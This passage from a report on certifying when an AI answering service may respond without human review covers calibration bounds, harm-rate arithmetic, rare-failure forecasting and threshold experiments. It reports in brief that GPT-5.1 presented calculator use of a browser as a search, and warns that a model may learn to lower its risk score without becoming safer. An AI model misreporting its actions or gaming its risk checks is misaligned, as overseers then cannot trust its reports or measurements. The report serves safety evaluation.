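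Lin and Dong use the second, asymptotic repair. With a 15% limit on the error rate, their method let the system answer about 7 percentage points more of the questions than Clopper-Pearson did, but its test error rate exceeded the limit in 7% to 14% of splits, compared with 1% to 3% for Clopper-Pearson. With only 100 calibration questions, their method's error rate exceeded the limit in 20% to 26% of splits.

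The rule as published also has a problem. It goes through the answers from most to least confident and keeps a running total, which falls by 0.15 for each correct answer and rises by 0.85 for each wrong one. It accepts answers only while the total stays at or below about −0.85. But the total after the first correct answer is only −0.15, so the rule stops immediately unless at least six answers tie for the highest confidence. The confidence scores for the medical questions would rarely tie, so the reported gains presumably come from a somewhat different rule.

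Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) propose SC-LEC in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*. SC-LEC builds on an earlier method, LEC, which picks the loosest threshold that meets the error limit on the calibration set after a small correction. They construct an example with 25 calibration answers in which LEC's error rate averages 20.8%, above the 20% limit.

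SC-LEC first uses one set of labels to certify a strict threshold, called an anchor, with some room to spare. It then loosens the threshold using a fresh set of labels, but only as far as the spare room would allow if every added answer were wrong. In one run on common-sense questions with a 20% error limit, the anchor had 0.0806 to spare per question received. Each wrong answer uses up 0.8, because it counts as 1 error against an allowance of 0.2. SC-LEC could therefore loosen the threshold to add up to 0.0806/0.8, or about 10%, of the calibration questions (275 of 2,738).

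Over 100 runs, this raised that model's average autonomy rate from 67.3% to 77.5%, with an error rate of only 7.8%. On trivia questions, the anchors left much less room for improvement, and the gain was at most 1.8 percentage points.

| Method | What it guarantees | Assumptions | Autonomy gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| COIN | The error rate at the chosen threshold is within the limit, with 95% confidence | Independent queries from one distribution, tested in a fixed order | Accepted 85% of correct answers, against 49% for an earlier method |
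| Asymptotic calibration, by Lin and Dong | The average error rate is within the limit as the calibration set grows without end | Independent queries from one distribution, and an autonomy rate that stays above zero | About 7 points more than Clopper-Pearson |
| SC-LEC | The error rate averaged over final calibration sets is within the limit, with 95% confidence in the anchor | Independent queries from one distribution, separate sets of labels, and a rule for breaking ties | 6 to 10 points above its anchor on common-sense questions |

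The gains aren't comparable because each method was measured against a different baseline. But Wang, Ye and colleagues compared SC-LEC with Learn then Test, and Learn then Test accepted more answers in 51 of 60 combinations of model, task and limit. Its guarantee is also more useful, since it applies to the threshold the operator uses. An operator concerned about harm has little reason to choose anything more elaborate than exact binomial bounds in a fixed order.

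### Eleven small models and 200 questions

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) shows that a small sample can rarely certify anything. Shen tested eleven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Each model chose an option and stated its confidence as a whole number.

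In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the correct option came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always picked the first option would have scored 100%. Shen first shuffled the options, which lowered that strategy's score to 24.8%.

For each task, Shen used 200 questions for calibration and the rest, 1,271 from ARC and 617 from TruthfulQA, for testing. The calibration step converted each model's stated confidence into a probability of being right without changing how its answers ranked by confidence. Shen then calculated Clopper-Pearson bounds, dividing a 5% allowance among all the distinct confidence values because each was a possible threshold.

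With a limit of 20% wrong answers, only three of the 22 pairs of model and task got a certificate.

| Model | Task | Certified autonomy rate | Error rate on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

With a limit of 10%, none did. Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on only 8.2% of the ARC test questions overall, so it would probably have met that limit, but 200 questions were too few to show it. A single threshold that accepted all 200 answers could be certified at 10% only if at most 12 of them (6%) were wrong. With 20 candidate thresholds, about the average number of distinct confidence values, the maximum falls to 8 (4%). If 8% of the calibration answers were wrong, Shen would have needed about 600 answers to certify a single threshold at 10%.

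Luck probably played a part at the 20% limit too. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the ARC test questions correctly, slightly more than Qwen2.5-7B's 87.9%, but it got no certificate.

The models' stated confidence was also a poor guide to which answers were wrong. Median confidence was between 80% and 100% for every pair, although accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. The AUROC was never above 0.66, where 0.5 is random ranking. Calibration reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to as little as 1.5 percentage points, but it couldn't improve the ranking.

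Calibration can still make individual decisions easier to explain. Qwen2.5-14B gave a wrong answer to a legal question about domestic violence, with 90% confidence. Shen's conversion lowered the confidence to 69.6%, just below the certified threshold of 70.2%, so the system escalated the question.

Shen also applied thresholds chosen on ARC to TruthfulQA for five of the models. All five exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Llama3.1-8B still answered 96% of the questions and got about half of them wrong.

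Recalibrating the confidence scores for each task helped in one case, reducing Gemma3-12B's excess from 12.6 points to 0.9, though the model's autonomy rate fell from 99% to 35%. It did not help Llama3.1-8B, whose confidence on TruthfulQA was almost unrelated to whether its answers were correct.

These are rates of wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and most of those answers would harm nobody. An operator can use the same calculation for harm, but its limit on the harm rate will usually be far below 10%. Its experts will also have to judge free-text answers instead of checking a letter against an answer key.

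### What voids a certificate

A certificate applies to one system and one stream of queries. If users start asking different questions, the old labels may be a poor guide to the new harm rate. Suppose regulators recall a drug, and answers to questions about it come to make up 5% of the invented service's autonomous answers at the 75% setting. The model doesn't account for the recall, so it gives these questions low risk scores, but 10% of its answers to them are harmful. The overall harm rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%, which is above the certified limit. The operator could not have predicted this rise from the original 2,000 labels.

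A sample can also differ from live traffic from the start. Staff already review escalated queries, so labeling them requires no extra review. But those queries all lie above the current threshold, so the operator can't use them to estimate how often answers below it do harm. The operator needs a random sample of all queries, or at least of all those it might automate.

A system needs a new certificate after any change to its model, instructions, reference documents or risk score. If a service fails its test and the operator adjusts the prompt until it passes on the same 2,000 queries, the test is no longer fair. For this reason, *Available Guardrails* (2026), a method for certifying several parts of a system at once, uses two sets of labels. The operator can use the first set freely to choose the score and the thresholds, but uses the second only for the final certificate. Repeated checks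 during a launch also need an allowance that covers all of them together.

The calculation assumes the experts' labels are correct. If the experts miss some harmful answers, the bound covers only the harm they recognise. The 95% bound at 75% autonomy is 0.419%, so the certificate still holds if the experts catch at least 84% of harmful answers and miss the others at random. If they catch only 70%, the corrected bound is 0.60%, which is above the limit. A bound based on labels from physicians who catch a third of mistakes, as in the study of AI-drafted patient messages, would be of very little use.

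Even with perfect labels and no change in the system, a certificate for the average harm rate can hide a subgroup with a dangerously high rate. At 75% autonomy, the invented service sends 7,500 answers a month, of which 7.55 are harmful on average. If children's doses account for 5% of all answers and for every harmful one, about 2% of parents who ask about a dose get a harmful answer, which is four times the limit even though the overall certificate is correct.

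The labelled sample would contain only about 75 answers to questions about children's doses, too few to certify a harm rate anywhere near 0.5%. *Available Guardrails* divides the error allowance between the groups and tests each group's thresholds in a fixed order. With two groups and a 5% allowance, each group needs at least 736 labelled answers, none of them harmful, to certify 0.5%. The operator can get these by sampling more questions about children's doses. Until it has them, it should escalate those questions by a fixed rule.

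## The risk of any harmful answer at all

A certificate that at most 0.5% of answers are harmful still allows 15 harmful answers among 3,000. Some operators and many of the people they serve care more about whether the system will harm anybody at all.

### From one answer to many

Let *p* be the probability that one autonomous answer is harmful, and *N* the number of autonomous answers in a period. Each answer is harmless with probability 1 − *p*. If the answers are independent, so that one harmful answer makes another neither more nor less likely, all *N* are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one harmful answer is therefore

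1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

The formula also assumes that *p* is the same for every answer. If *p* varies, as it does between the invented service's bands, the operator multiplies together each answer's chance of being harmless and subtracts the product from 1. When harm is rare, the result is very close to 1 − e^(−*λ*), where *λ* is the expected number of harmful answers.

In the invented service, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 26% a month at 30% autonomy, 79% at 55%, and above 99.9% at 75%. Even at 30% autonomy, the chance reaches 97% over a year.

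The chance of at least one harmful answer is almost equal to the expected number of harmful answers when both are small, so the two are easy to confuse. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and answers one in a million harmfully. This model gives an average of one harmful answer a day, and the paper mistakenly treats that average as the chance of a harmful answer on a given day. The chance is about 63%, so more than a third of days would pass without one.

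### How much evidence a low chance requires

Solving the formula for *p* shows that the chance of any harm stays below a limit *P* if *p* is below about −ln(1 − *P*)/*N*. At 30% autonomy, the invented service sends 3,000 answers a month. To keep the monthly chance below 5%, *p* must be below about 0.0017%, or one harmful answer in 58,500. Band A's true rate is about six times that limit.

If a sample of *n* answers contains no harmful ones, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/*n*, so the operator would need about 175,000 reviewed answers to show that *p* is low enough. That is nearly five years of traffic at 3,000 answers a month, and reviewing them at $5 each would cost about $875,000. If one of the answers were harmful, the operator would need about 277,000.

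A larger service has more answers to review, but it also needs a lower *p*, so the sample always has to be about 58 times the number of answers in one period. By the same arithmetic, if experts review every answer for a month and find no harm, they can conclude only that the chance of harm next month is below 95%. A full year of such reviews with no harm found lowers that bound to 22%.

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied the same formula to programs that control aircraft. They calculated that a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for over a million years on average before its first failure in testing, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*,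 found that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries.

To speed up the test, a model can draft answers to 175,000 stored queries much faster than customers would send them, but experts still have to judge the drafts. The experts' mistakes also matter more when harmful answers are this rare, because overlooking a single one could change the result. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make a similar point about conventional software in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. As faster computers made long tests practical, doubts about whether the test itself could be trusted became more important.

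Littlewood and Strigini see three honest options for an operator when nobody can demonstrate the required safety in advance: run the system with limited confidence, decide not to run it, or set a less strict requirement and defend it openly as a social choice about acceptable risk. A risk certificate does not justify calling the system "proven safe" if customers will take that to mean that nobody will be harmed.

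### When one fault produces many harmful answers

Answers from one system are rarely independent. If a pharmacy's reference document has a decimal point in the wrong place, the assistant may give the wrong dose to everyone who asks about that drug until somebody notices. The model itself can also cause the same error in many answers. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 often used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. That probably harmed few people, but a model could also repeatedly leave out a drug warning.

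Suppose each fault produces *m* harmful answers and the faults are independent. If the expected number of harmful answers is *λ*, the expected number of faults is *λ*/*m*, and the chance of any harmful answer is about 1 − e^(−*λ*/*m*). In the table, the expected number of harmful answers a month stays at 0.3 for 30% autonomy and 7.55 for 75%.

| Harmful answers per fault | Chance of any harm in a month at 30% autonomy | Chance at 75% autonomy |
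|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | Above 99.9% |
| 10 | 3% | 53% |
| 30 | 1% | 22% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 7% |

With the same average, larger faults make a harmful month less likely but much worse. An operator who tracked only the chance of any harm would think the last row was the safest.

Services often have shared faults as well as isolated errors. If the service at 30% autonomy also has a 1% chance each month of a faulty document that produces 200 harmful answers, the chance of any harm rises only from 26% to 27%, but the expected number of harmful answers rises from 0.3 to 2.3 a month.

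Shared faults also weaken the evidence from a large sample. If the operator tests 175,000 answers against the same set of documents, it learns little about errors that staff might add to those documents next month. To show with 95% confidence that such faults arise in fewer than 5% of months, it would need 59 months in a row without one, and labelling more answers each month wouldn't shorten that. The operator has more control over the size of a fault, which it can limit by checking documents before they go live and recording which ones each answer used.

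Adding a second model as a check helps less than it would if the two models failed independently. Butler and Finelli criticise the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently, an assumption that engineers could not verify at very low failure rates. In Shaikh's programming test, described earlier, 17% of the tasks defeated both models, compared with about 7% expected if their failures had been independent.

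### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Running a model until it fails takes too much computation to be feasible when the probability of failure is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). Researchers have therefore tried to predict rare failures from tests that contain few or no failures.

A model can answer the same query differently, so a query that produces a harmless answer once may produce a harmful one the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. They estimate the highest elicitation probability among many more queries than they test.

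Their method uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. They convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score is usually a nearly linear function of that score. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%.

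Jones and colleagues also forecast aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of *n* queries produces the behaviour. The any-harm formula gives this chance if each query has its own probability. They found that aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous.

Researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. In most of these tests, the behaviour they forecast was the model producing one fixed harmful sentence, because they could compute its probability without drawing thousands of answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method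 that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

The forecasts of aggregate risk were less precise. With 1,000 test queries, they were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. An error that large means the true chance could be 0.05% or 20% when the forecast is 1%. The forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer about a problem, but too rough to show that a service meets a 5% cap.

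Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most about a thousand times larger than their test sets. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real users may change what they ask. Because each forecast depends on only ten scores, it can vary a lot between test sets.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a more serious weakness. They used real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

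The method can fail in this way when a test set lacks a rare kind of input. In another of their experiments, 0.32% of prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. A straight line fitted to the ordinary prompts can't predict the effect of a kind of prompt that behaves differently. A pharmacy could have the same problem with questions about a newly recalled drug.

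Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its worst scores follow the line used for the forecast. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60 in two artificial settings, but they warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

Angell and colleagues improve a different step, measuring the risk of a single query. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, sample from the altered version, and correct for the alteration. A harmful answer that is 2,000 times as likely in the altered version counts as 1/2,000 of an answer. If 100 of 500 sampled answers are harmful and all have this weight, the estimated risk for the original model is (100/2,000)/500, or one in 10,000. In practice, the alteration raises the likelihood of some answers more than others, so each gets its own weight.

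Their results also show that testing each query once reveals little about its risk. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once, it complied with 1.6% of them. Over 10,000 attempts each, it complied at least once with 74%. Innocent rewording also changed the risk. For one request to another model, Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was below one in a million, but for the worst of 25 paraphrases it was 19%. The method requires access to the model's weights, which an operator who rents a model usually lacks, and it relies on a judge model to recognise harm.

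OpenAI's approach is closer to what an operator could do. It takes past conversations, removes the old model's last reply, and has the new model write another. The typical forecast of how often an unwanted behaviour would occur was off by a factor of 1.5, though some errors were far larger. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The invented service's target of one in 58,500 is frequent enough to measure, but OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations, and the service would take almost 11 years to collect that many.

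### Four readings of the aim

"We don't want the system to harm anyone" can mean at least four different rules. The table applies these rules to the invented service. Its figures include only harm from automated answers.

| Aim | Example of a rule | Highest autonomy rate | What the rule overlooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero tolerance | No harmful answer, ever | 0% | Harm from human answers and delays |
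| Cap on the chance per period | At most a 5% chance of any harm in a month | 0% | How many people one fault harms |
| Budget of expected harms | At most 10 harmful answers a month on average | 75% | How serious each harm is |
| Limits by severity | The same budget, and at most 0.1 serious harms a month | 55% | Whether harms come singly or all at once |

Under the 5% cap, the service would answer no queries on its own, because answering all of band A would carry a 26% chance of at least one harmful answer a month. It could answer about 513 band A queries a month and stay below the cap, but that is only 5% of its traffic. A company could also evade such a cap by splitting its service. Ten independent services that each have a 5% chance of giving a harmful answer have a 40% chance of giving at least one between them.

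A budget of expected harms avoids this problem because expected numbers add up across services and months, even when harmful answers share a cause. But it treats a 1% chance of 200 harmful answers the same as two isolated ones, and a missed overdose the same as a mild rash.

The last row assumes that one in 20 harmful answers is serious. The expected number of serious harms is then about 0.08 a month at 55% autonomy and 0.38 at 75%, so the stricter limit sets the threshold. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a similar rule in aviation, which requires fewer than one "catastrophic failure condition" per billion hours of flight.

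Limits by severity are probably the best of the four, because they concentrate caution where mistakes are worst. But they are no easier to verify than the others. To show that 5,500 answers a month cause at most 0.1 serious harms, the operator would need to review about 165,000 answers and find no serious harm. The operator should also limit the size of any single fault, which none of the four rules does.

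### Does zero tolerance mean zero autonomy?

No real system has a *p* of exactly zero, so the chance of a harmful automated answer is zero only if *N* is zero. Anyone who will not accept any such chance must therefore escalate every query. This argument is correct for automated answers.

But people also give harmful answers. At the human error rate assumed earlier, escalating every query leads to 20 harmful answers a month, compared with 10.55 at 55% autonomy. Someone who wants as few customers as possible to be harmed should therefore let the AI answer some queries. The service could avoid all harmful answers only by closing, which would leave customers without help they may need.

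RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* makes the same case for self-driving cars. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves found that introducing the cars when they are just better than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

This reply justifies autonomy only where it reduces harm, which in the invented service means bands A and B. The comparison also has to include shared faults, because a faulty document can harm hundreds of customers, while a pharmacist's slip usually harms one. A 1% chance each month of a fault that produced 1,000 harmful answers would add 10 harmful answers to the monthly average, making 55% autonomy slightly worse than none.

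Some people may still think harm from a machine is worse than the same harm from a person, perhaps because nobody takes responsibility for it. That is a coherent reason to insist on zero autonomy. Without the large shared fault, however, zero autonomy means accepting about nine more harmful answers a month.

### Banning a few topics

A middle course is to apply zero tolerance only to the most dangerous topics, such as overdoses and children's doses, and always escalate them. The operator then doesn't have to prove that *p* is tiny for the questions where mistakes are worst.

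Suppose the banned topics account for 4% of the answers the service sends at 55% autonomy but 90% of the serious harms. The ban adds 220 escalations a month, at a cost of $1,100. With the ban, automated answers are expected to cause one serious harm every 11 years, instead of about one every 13 months.

That assumes the system recognises every question on a banned topic. If it missed 12 in 90, as the Indian maternal health chatbot did with emergencies, the operator could expect a serious harm about every five years. This is still much better than no ban, but the operator should search the automated answers for banned questions that the system missed.

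A ban also makes sense only if the people who take over do better than the system, and soon enough to help. Leaving an overdose question overnight for a pharmacist may be more dangerous than giving an imperfect automated answer, so the service needs someone on call or a suitable holding message. The list of banned topics should stay short, because an operator who adds a topic after every mistake will gradually return to escalating everything, including questions the system answers more safely than the staff.

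## Experiments that locate the threshold

To set a threshold, an operator needs to know how often the system and the staff would each give harmful answers to queries near it. The operator can replay past queries, run the system in shadow mode, audit answers that users have already received, or assign queries at random to the system or to staff. Random assignment provides the most information about live use, but it gives some users automated answers to questions that staff would otherwise have handled. Replaying past queries provides the least information, though no users receive unreviewed answers.

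### Replaying past queries

In a replay, the operator runs the system on stored queries and records a risk score and a draft answer for each. Experts label the drafts, and the operator calculates the autonomy rate and harm rate at every threshold. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* warns that connecting an early version of the system to live patient records could put the data at risk, so that version can run on a separate platform.

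Replays can be very large if nobody has to grade the drafts. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that compared AI replies with real ones in 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend more time editing drafts than they would writing replies themselves. But similarity to a real reply is a poor measure of harm, because a draft can differ from the doctor's reply and still be safe, or match it except for one wrong dose.

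Expert grading comes closer to measuring harm but covers far fewer queries. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) ran 51 past messages from cancer patients through three AI systems. Six clinicians rated the drafts without knowing which system wrote them. Two systems built by the hospital averaged 4.27 and 4.39 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 2.95 for the one supplied with the hospital's records software. But agreement between clinicians was only 0.25 out of a possible 1 on correctness, compared with 0.61 on empathy. An operator whose experts disagree this much about correctness should improve its definition of harm before paying for more labels.

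Cao and colleagues also left out messages that depended on attached images or on earlier exchanges the models couldn't see. That is reasonable for comparing systems, but a live service gets such messages too, so a threshold chosen on the easier set could let the AI answer too many queries on its own.

A replay has to use the same setup as the live service. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions under six conditions, which varied the reference material the models received and how they used it. These conditions explained more of the variation in every safety measure than the model family did. An operator who tests a model without the reference documents it will use may therefore learn little about the live service.

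Even a faithful replay can't show whether users would misread the draft, ask a follow-up question, or act on the advice.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the system drafts an answer to every live query, but staff write and send all the replies. The operator records the score, the draft, the staff's reply and how long the reply took to write. Experts can then grade both answers to the same query, which gives the harm rates of the system and the staff on current traffic. Staff shouldn't see the drafts, because they might copy the errors.

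Some queries have no staff reply to compare with the system's answer. In the New York study described earlier, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, the system drafted replies to all messages, including the 80% that received no response. Many of those messages may not have needed one. For the rest, the fair comparison is between the system's draft and no reply.

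Users never read the AI's drafts in shadow mode, so a shadow-mode trial can't show whether users would have understood the drafts or whether a faster reply would have prevented harm. Shadow mode also saves no staff time, so few operators will want to run it for long.

### The missing labels

Once the system is live, each query goes either to the system or to staff, and the operator sees only the result of that choice. Suppose the system in the invented service answers bands A and B, and the operator is considering adding band C. The operator knows what happened when staff answered band C queries, but not what would have happened if the system had. Data from bands A and B can't be used to estimate this, because band C's harm rate is six times band B's. Running the service for another year at the same threshold wouldn't provide the missing data.

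*Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (Owen and Varian, 2018) mentions a similar problem in an old experiment on whether daily milk improved schoolchildren's health in Lanarkshire. Some schools gave the milk to the pupils they thought needed it most. That may have been the best use of the milk, but it badly damaged the comparison between pupils who got milk and those who didn't.

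An operator can recover most of the missing labels by having the system keep drafting answers to escalated queries without sending them. Each draft takes one more model call, and experts need to grade only a sample.

Labels are also missing for the answers the system does send, because nobody reviews them. A random audit fills this gap. The operator can audit suspicious answers more often than others, as long as it sets and records each answer's chance of selection before drawing the sample. Each harmful answer found then counts as 1 divided by that chance:

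estimated number of harmful answers = Σ *yᵢ*/*πᵢ*.

The sum runs over the reviewed answers. *yᵢ* is 1 if answer *i* is harmful and 0 if not, and *πᵢ* is the probability that it is reviewed. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting.

Suppose the service reviews 10% of the answers it sends in bands A and B, and 50% of the unsent drafts in band C.

| | Answers in a month | Chance of review | Reviewed | Harmful answers found | Weight | Estimated harmful answers |
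|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, sent | 5,500 | 10% | 550 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| C, unsent drafts | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| All three bands | 7,500 | | 1,550 | 3 | | 6 |

The operator estimates that 6 of the 7,500 answers (0.08%) would be harmful if the system answered all three bands. The true average is 7.55 (0.10%). Without the weights, the estimate would be 3 in 1,550 (0.19%), which is much too high because reviewers checked a larger share of the answers in bands where harm was more common.

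Weighted estimates can vary widely. A single harmful answer from band A or B would have added 10 to the total, so the operator should combine several months of data and avoid very small chances of review. Weighting also can't account for answers that had no chance of review. An operator who investigates only complaints will miss the harm that nobody complains about, and this sample can't be used to judge whether band D is safe.

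### Auditing a live service

*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes a live service with partial review. Grow Therapy, a US company, offers therapy clients an AI coach between sessions. Over about ten months, clients had 352,649 conversations with the coach, and no person approved its messages before they were sent.

A second model checked each client message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts. If it found a serious concern, the system paused the conversation, displayed crisis resources and notified the client's therapist. Another model scored every conversation for quality and safety. Clinicians reviewed a subset of the conversations. They sampled low-scoring and unusually long ones at higher rates and included a random selection of unflagged ones.

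Clinicians found low quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. That makes the flags useful, but most poor conversations may still be unflagged. If the model flagged 10% of conversations, for example, the other 90% would contain about 69% of the poor ones. The operator would learn about those only from the random sample.

The reviews also led Grow Therapy to change a threshold, because clinicians found that the safety model was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources. Scult and colleagues report that the change reduced false alarms without causing the model to miss more real concerns, but they give no figures. They also omit the number of conversations reviewed and the share that were poor, so outsiders can't calculate a harm rate. Three of the five researchers work for the company.

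*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of published studies, found that only a few of the studies had continuing human oversight, and most of the others reported no human monitoring while people used the chatbot.

In a small study, a doctor can watch every conversation as it happens. For *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested Google's medical chatbot AMIE at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. AMIE questioned 100 patients before their urgent care appointments and told them about possible diagnoses. Its messages went straight to the patients, but a physician watched on a shared screen and had instructions to stop the chat if there was potential for clinical harm, serious distress, danger to anyone, or a request to end it.

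The physicians stopped none of the 100 conversations, so the true rate of stopped conversations could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The researchers switched to a faster model after 50 conversations, and the upper limit for each model alone is about 6%.

Three conversations did lead a physician to speak to the patient. One physician checked for a possible emergency, another clarified when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's description of a past operation as upcoming. The advice about emergency care may have corrected a dangerous omission, so an operator running a similar study should record every correction as well as every stop.

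Audits and live supervision show how users respond to the system's answers. They can't show whether those users would have done better with staff.

### Assigning work at random

Random assignment can answer that question, because the two groups differ only by chance before they get their answers. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. For 17 days in August 2024, 302 customer-service workers supervised an AI agent that handled some of their standard chats, while 345 others handled all their chats themselves. The researchers compared the two groups before and after the agent was introduced, using 680,676 chats.

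Only 5.8% of the chats were of types the agent could handle. It shortened these chats by 16.8% on average and had no clear effect on how often customers came back with the same problem within seven days. But customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale.

The agent handled 11,069 chats under supervision, and 35% never went to a worker. The chats it finished alone were 64.6% shorter than similar chats in the control group. Chats were 19.1% longer when they went to a worker because the agent couldn't solve the problem, and 40.8% longer when they did because the customer was frustrated. An operator that counted only the chats its AI finished alone would therefore greatly overstate the time saved. These comparisons rely on matching similar chats, so they are weaker evidence than the overall result.

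Giving workers the agent also raised ratings by 0.09 points on chats it wasn't involved in, apparently because the workers had more attention to spare. If Alibaba had randomised chats instead of workers, the comparison would have missed this effect because the same staff would have handled both groups.

The experiment can't show where a threshold should be, because the company chose the agent's chats by type of problem rather than by risk score, and the researchers didn't measure harm.

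### Randomising only the disputed queries

A more informative trial for setting a threshold randomises only the queries between the current threshold and the proposed one. Suppose the hypothetical service wants to raise its threshold from 0.1% to 1%. It still answers queries in bands A and B and escalates those in bands D and E. It sends a random half of band C to the system and the other half to staff.

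Statisticians call this a tie-breaker design. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) presents it as a trade-off between statistical and ethical aims. Randomising every query would give more information, but the system would answer some very dangerous queries, and staff would spend time on very safe ones.

Owen and Varian calculate how much information this trade-off loses, assuming that outcomes change linearly with the score and that scores are spread evenly. They find that randomising everybody is four times as efficient as using a fixed threshold and comparing the people on either side. Randomising the middle half is 2.3 times as efficient, and randomising the middle fifth 1.2 times. Harm in the invented service rises much faster than linearly, so its operator should compare only the randomised band C queries with each other.

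The operator needs to define the outcomes before the trial starts and measure them in the same way on both routes.

| Outcome | Query assigned to the system | Query assigned to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, by severity | Harmful answers, including omissions, and harm after any later hand-off | Harmful answers, including omissions, and harm from waiting |
| Resolution | Problem solved, with no repeat contact within seven days | The same |
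| Waiting time | Time until a usable answer, including any hand-off | Time until a usable answer |
| Staff time | Minutes spent on hand-offs, complaints and corrections | Minutes spent answering, and on complaints and corrections |

If the system answers a customer who then demands to speak to a person, everything that happens afterwards still counts towards the system's results. Otherwise, the results would leave out its hardest cases.

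### Why a trial can rarely measure harm

Harmful answers in band C are so rare that a trial needs a huge number of queries to compare the two routes. The usual formula for the number in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two harm rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power). If the system's harm rate is 0.3% and the staff's is 0.2%, *n* is about 39,000 per group. Band C has 2,000 queries a month, so filling both groups would take more than three years, and the model would probably be obsolete long before then.

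A trial in band D, where the system's harm rate is 2%, would need only about 520 queries in each group and would finish in three weeks. But the system would give about ten harmful answers during the trial, and the operator could learn the same harm rate from unsent drafts.

Grading drafts in shadow mode also makes the band C comparison easier, because each query provides both a draft and a staff reply. If the system and staff make mistakes independently, the operator needs about 39,000 queries in total, collected over about 20 months, instead of 78,000. It still has to pay experts to grade 78,000 drafts and staff replies, which costs roughly $390,000 at $5 each.

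The operator may not need to detect such a small difference. If an escalation costs $5 and a harmful answer $500, escalating is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of harm by more than one percentage point. A trial needs about 400 queries in each group to rule out a difference that large. This figure is rough because each group would contain only about one harmful answer, so a careful operator might double it. If a harmful answer costs $5,000, the break-even difference is 0.1 percentage points, which is exactly the true difference in band C. No trial could then show which route is cheaper, because both would cost the same on average.

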